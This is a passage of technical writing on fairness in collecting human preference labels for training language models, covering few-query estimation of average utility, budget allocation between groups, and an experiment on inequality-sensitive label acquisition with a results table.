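*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that, under its model of how people answer, one question per person is enough to estimate average utility. If utility depends on $d$ features, the number of people needed grows in proportion to $d$ and does not depend on the size of the population. The paper also proposes using the variance to penalise inequality, but the mean and variance do not determine the lowest utility. If half of all users have a utility of 0.4 and half have 0.6, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Both stay the same if 95 per cent of users have about 0.52 and the rest have about 0.06, but the lowest utility falls from 0.4 to about 0.06.

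*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies how to divide a sampling budget between two groups served by one prediction model. Its rule, which resembles the standard survey method of Neyman allocation, gives more observations to groups that have more weight in the planner's objective and whose data vary more. A maximin designer doesn't know in advance which group will have the most weight, so a reasonable approach is to take a small sample from everyone and then concentrate on people who might plausibly be the worst off. In the earlier table, measuring user B again is more useful than measuring user A again, and further measurements of a user measured at 8 with a standard error of 0.5 can wait.

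Methods built for a single reward model can work against this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes algorithms that choose the comparisons expected to reveal most about the reward, and others that choose the annotators whose expertise should help most. Asking the most reliable annotators is efficient if everyone shares one reward function, but if people want different things, it leaves the preferences of the least consistent choosers poorly estimated.

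### An experiment in welfare-aware collection

*Who Should We Listen to More* includes the distribution of feedback in the objective. A language model first predicts each person's choices in many comparisons, and the designer can pay to replace some of these predictions with the person's real choices. A person's "supervision utility" is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels used for them, whether predicted or real, and real choices are treated as having no error. The designer maximises a sum of powers of these utilities, as in the power means described earlier. In the setting that gives most priority to badly represented people, the same improvement counts 2.5 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.7 as for someone with a utility of 0.9.

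The designer can't see the errors before buying the labels, so three other language models supply a second opinion. If the first model gives a probability $p$ and the others average $q$, the expected squared error is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The algorithm repeatedly buys the label that adds the most to estimated welfare and updates that person's utility. Each further label for the same person adds less, so this simple procedure finds the exact optimum of the estimated objective.

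The researchers tested it on fictional users whose preferences a language model generated, and on real answers to opinion surveys. The table shows accuracy on one dataset of each kind when the designer obtains a fifth of the labels. The "worst tenth" are the people with the least accurate labels at the end. The inequality-sensitive setting also gives double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of people.

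| Labels bought | Fictional African users: average | Worst tenth | US Midwest respondents: average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 42.7 | 23.9 |
| Random fifth | 85.5 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 35.8 |
| Algorithm, average objective | 90.4 | 87.5 | 58.4 | 39.8 |
| Algorithm, inequality-sensitive | 90.2 | 87.1 | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| True errors known, average objective | 96.8 | 94.6 | 62.7 | 44.2 |
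| True errors known, inequality-sensitive | 96.7 | 95.1 | 62.7 | 59.8 |

Most of the gain for the worst tenth comes from finding wrong predictions, whoever they concern. In the four main collections of fictional users, making the objective sensitive to inequality, without the double weight, raised the worst tenth by at most 0.3 points. The last two rows show that the objective can matter far more. If the designer knew the true errors for the survey respondents, the inequality-sensitive choice would raise the worst tenth by almost 16 points without lowering the average. The algorithm gained less than one point because it could not identify accurately enough which respondents the predictions were wrong for.

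Giving extra weight to people who start out badly represented did not solve this. In the inequality-sensitive setting, doubling the weight of the tenth with the lowest estimated accuracy at the start gained those people 3.3 to 3.8 points over the average objective. But the worst tenth at the end scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower, because other people had fallen into it.

The researchers also used the fictional users' labels to train a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO. Acquiring all the labels produced an average improvement of only 1.4 to 1.9 points, and acquiring a fifth of them in the inequality-sensitive setting achieved 75 to 86 per cent of that improvement. In the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, the choice of priorities changed the result by at most 0.13 points for users in the training data. Better labels helped the trained model, but the experiment gives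 little evidence that distributing them more fairly also helps.

### Accurate measurement is not welfare

A person can have a high supervision utility and still be badly served. Suppose the designer predicts 95 per cent of one user's choices, and those choices all show that the user dislikes the assistant's replies. Another user is harder to predict but is delighted with almost every reply. The first user needs a better policy, whereas the designer needs at most to ask the second a few more questions. Making their labels equally accurate helps the designer see the difference in welfare but doesn't reduce it.

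The accuracy measure can also direct questions to people with little to gain. If someone is indifferent between two replies and the model correctly predicts even odds, the expected squared error is still 0.25, so a person who is indifferent throughout has a supervision utility of 0.75. Someone who picks one reply 95 per cent of the time when the model predicts 80 per cent has a higher utility, 0.93, even though the model's prediction is wrong only for this second person. An inequality-sensitive designer would give priority to the first person, even though that person's answers can't improve the policy.

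Collecting more comparisons also doesn't fix the arbitrary zero in each person's utility scale. Standard errors measure the noise in people's choices, so they shrink as the data grow, even if the designer has placed someone's whole scale too high. That person may be the worst off even though every estimate of their utility is high and has a small standard error.
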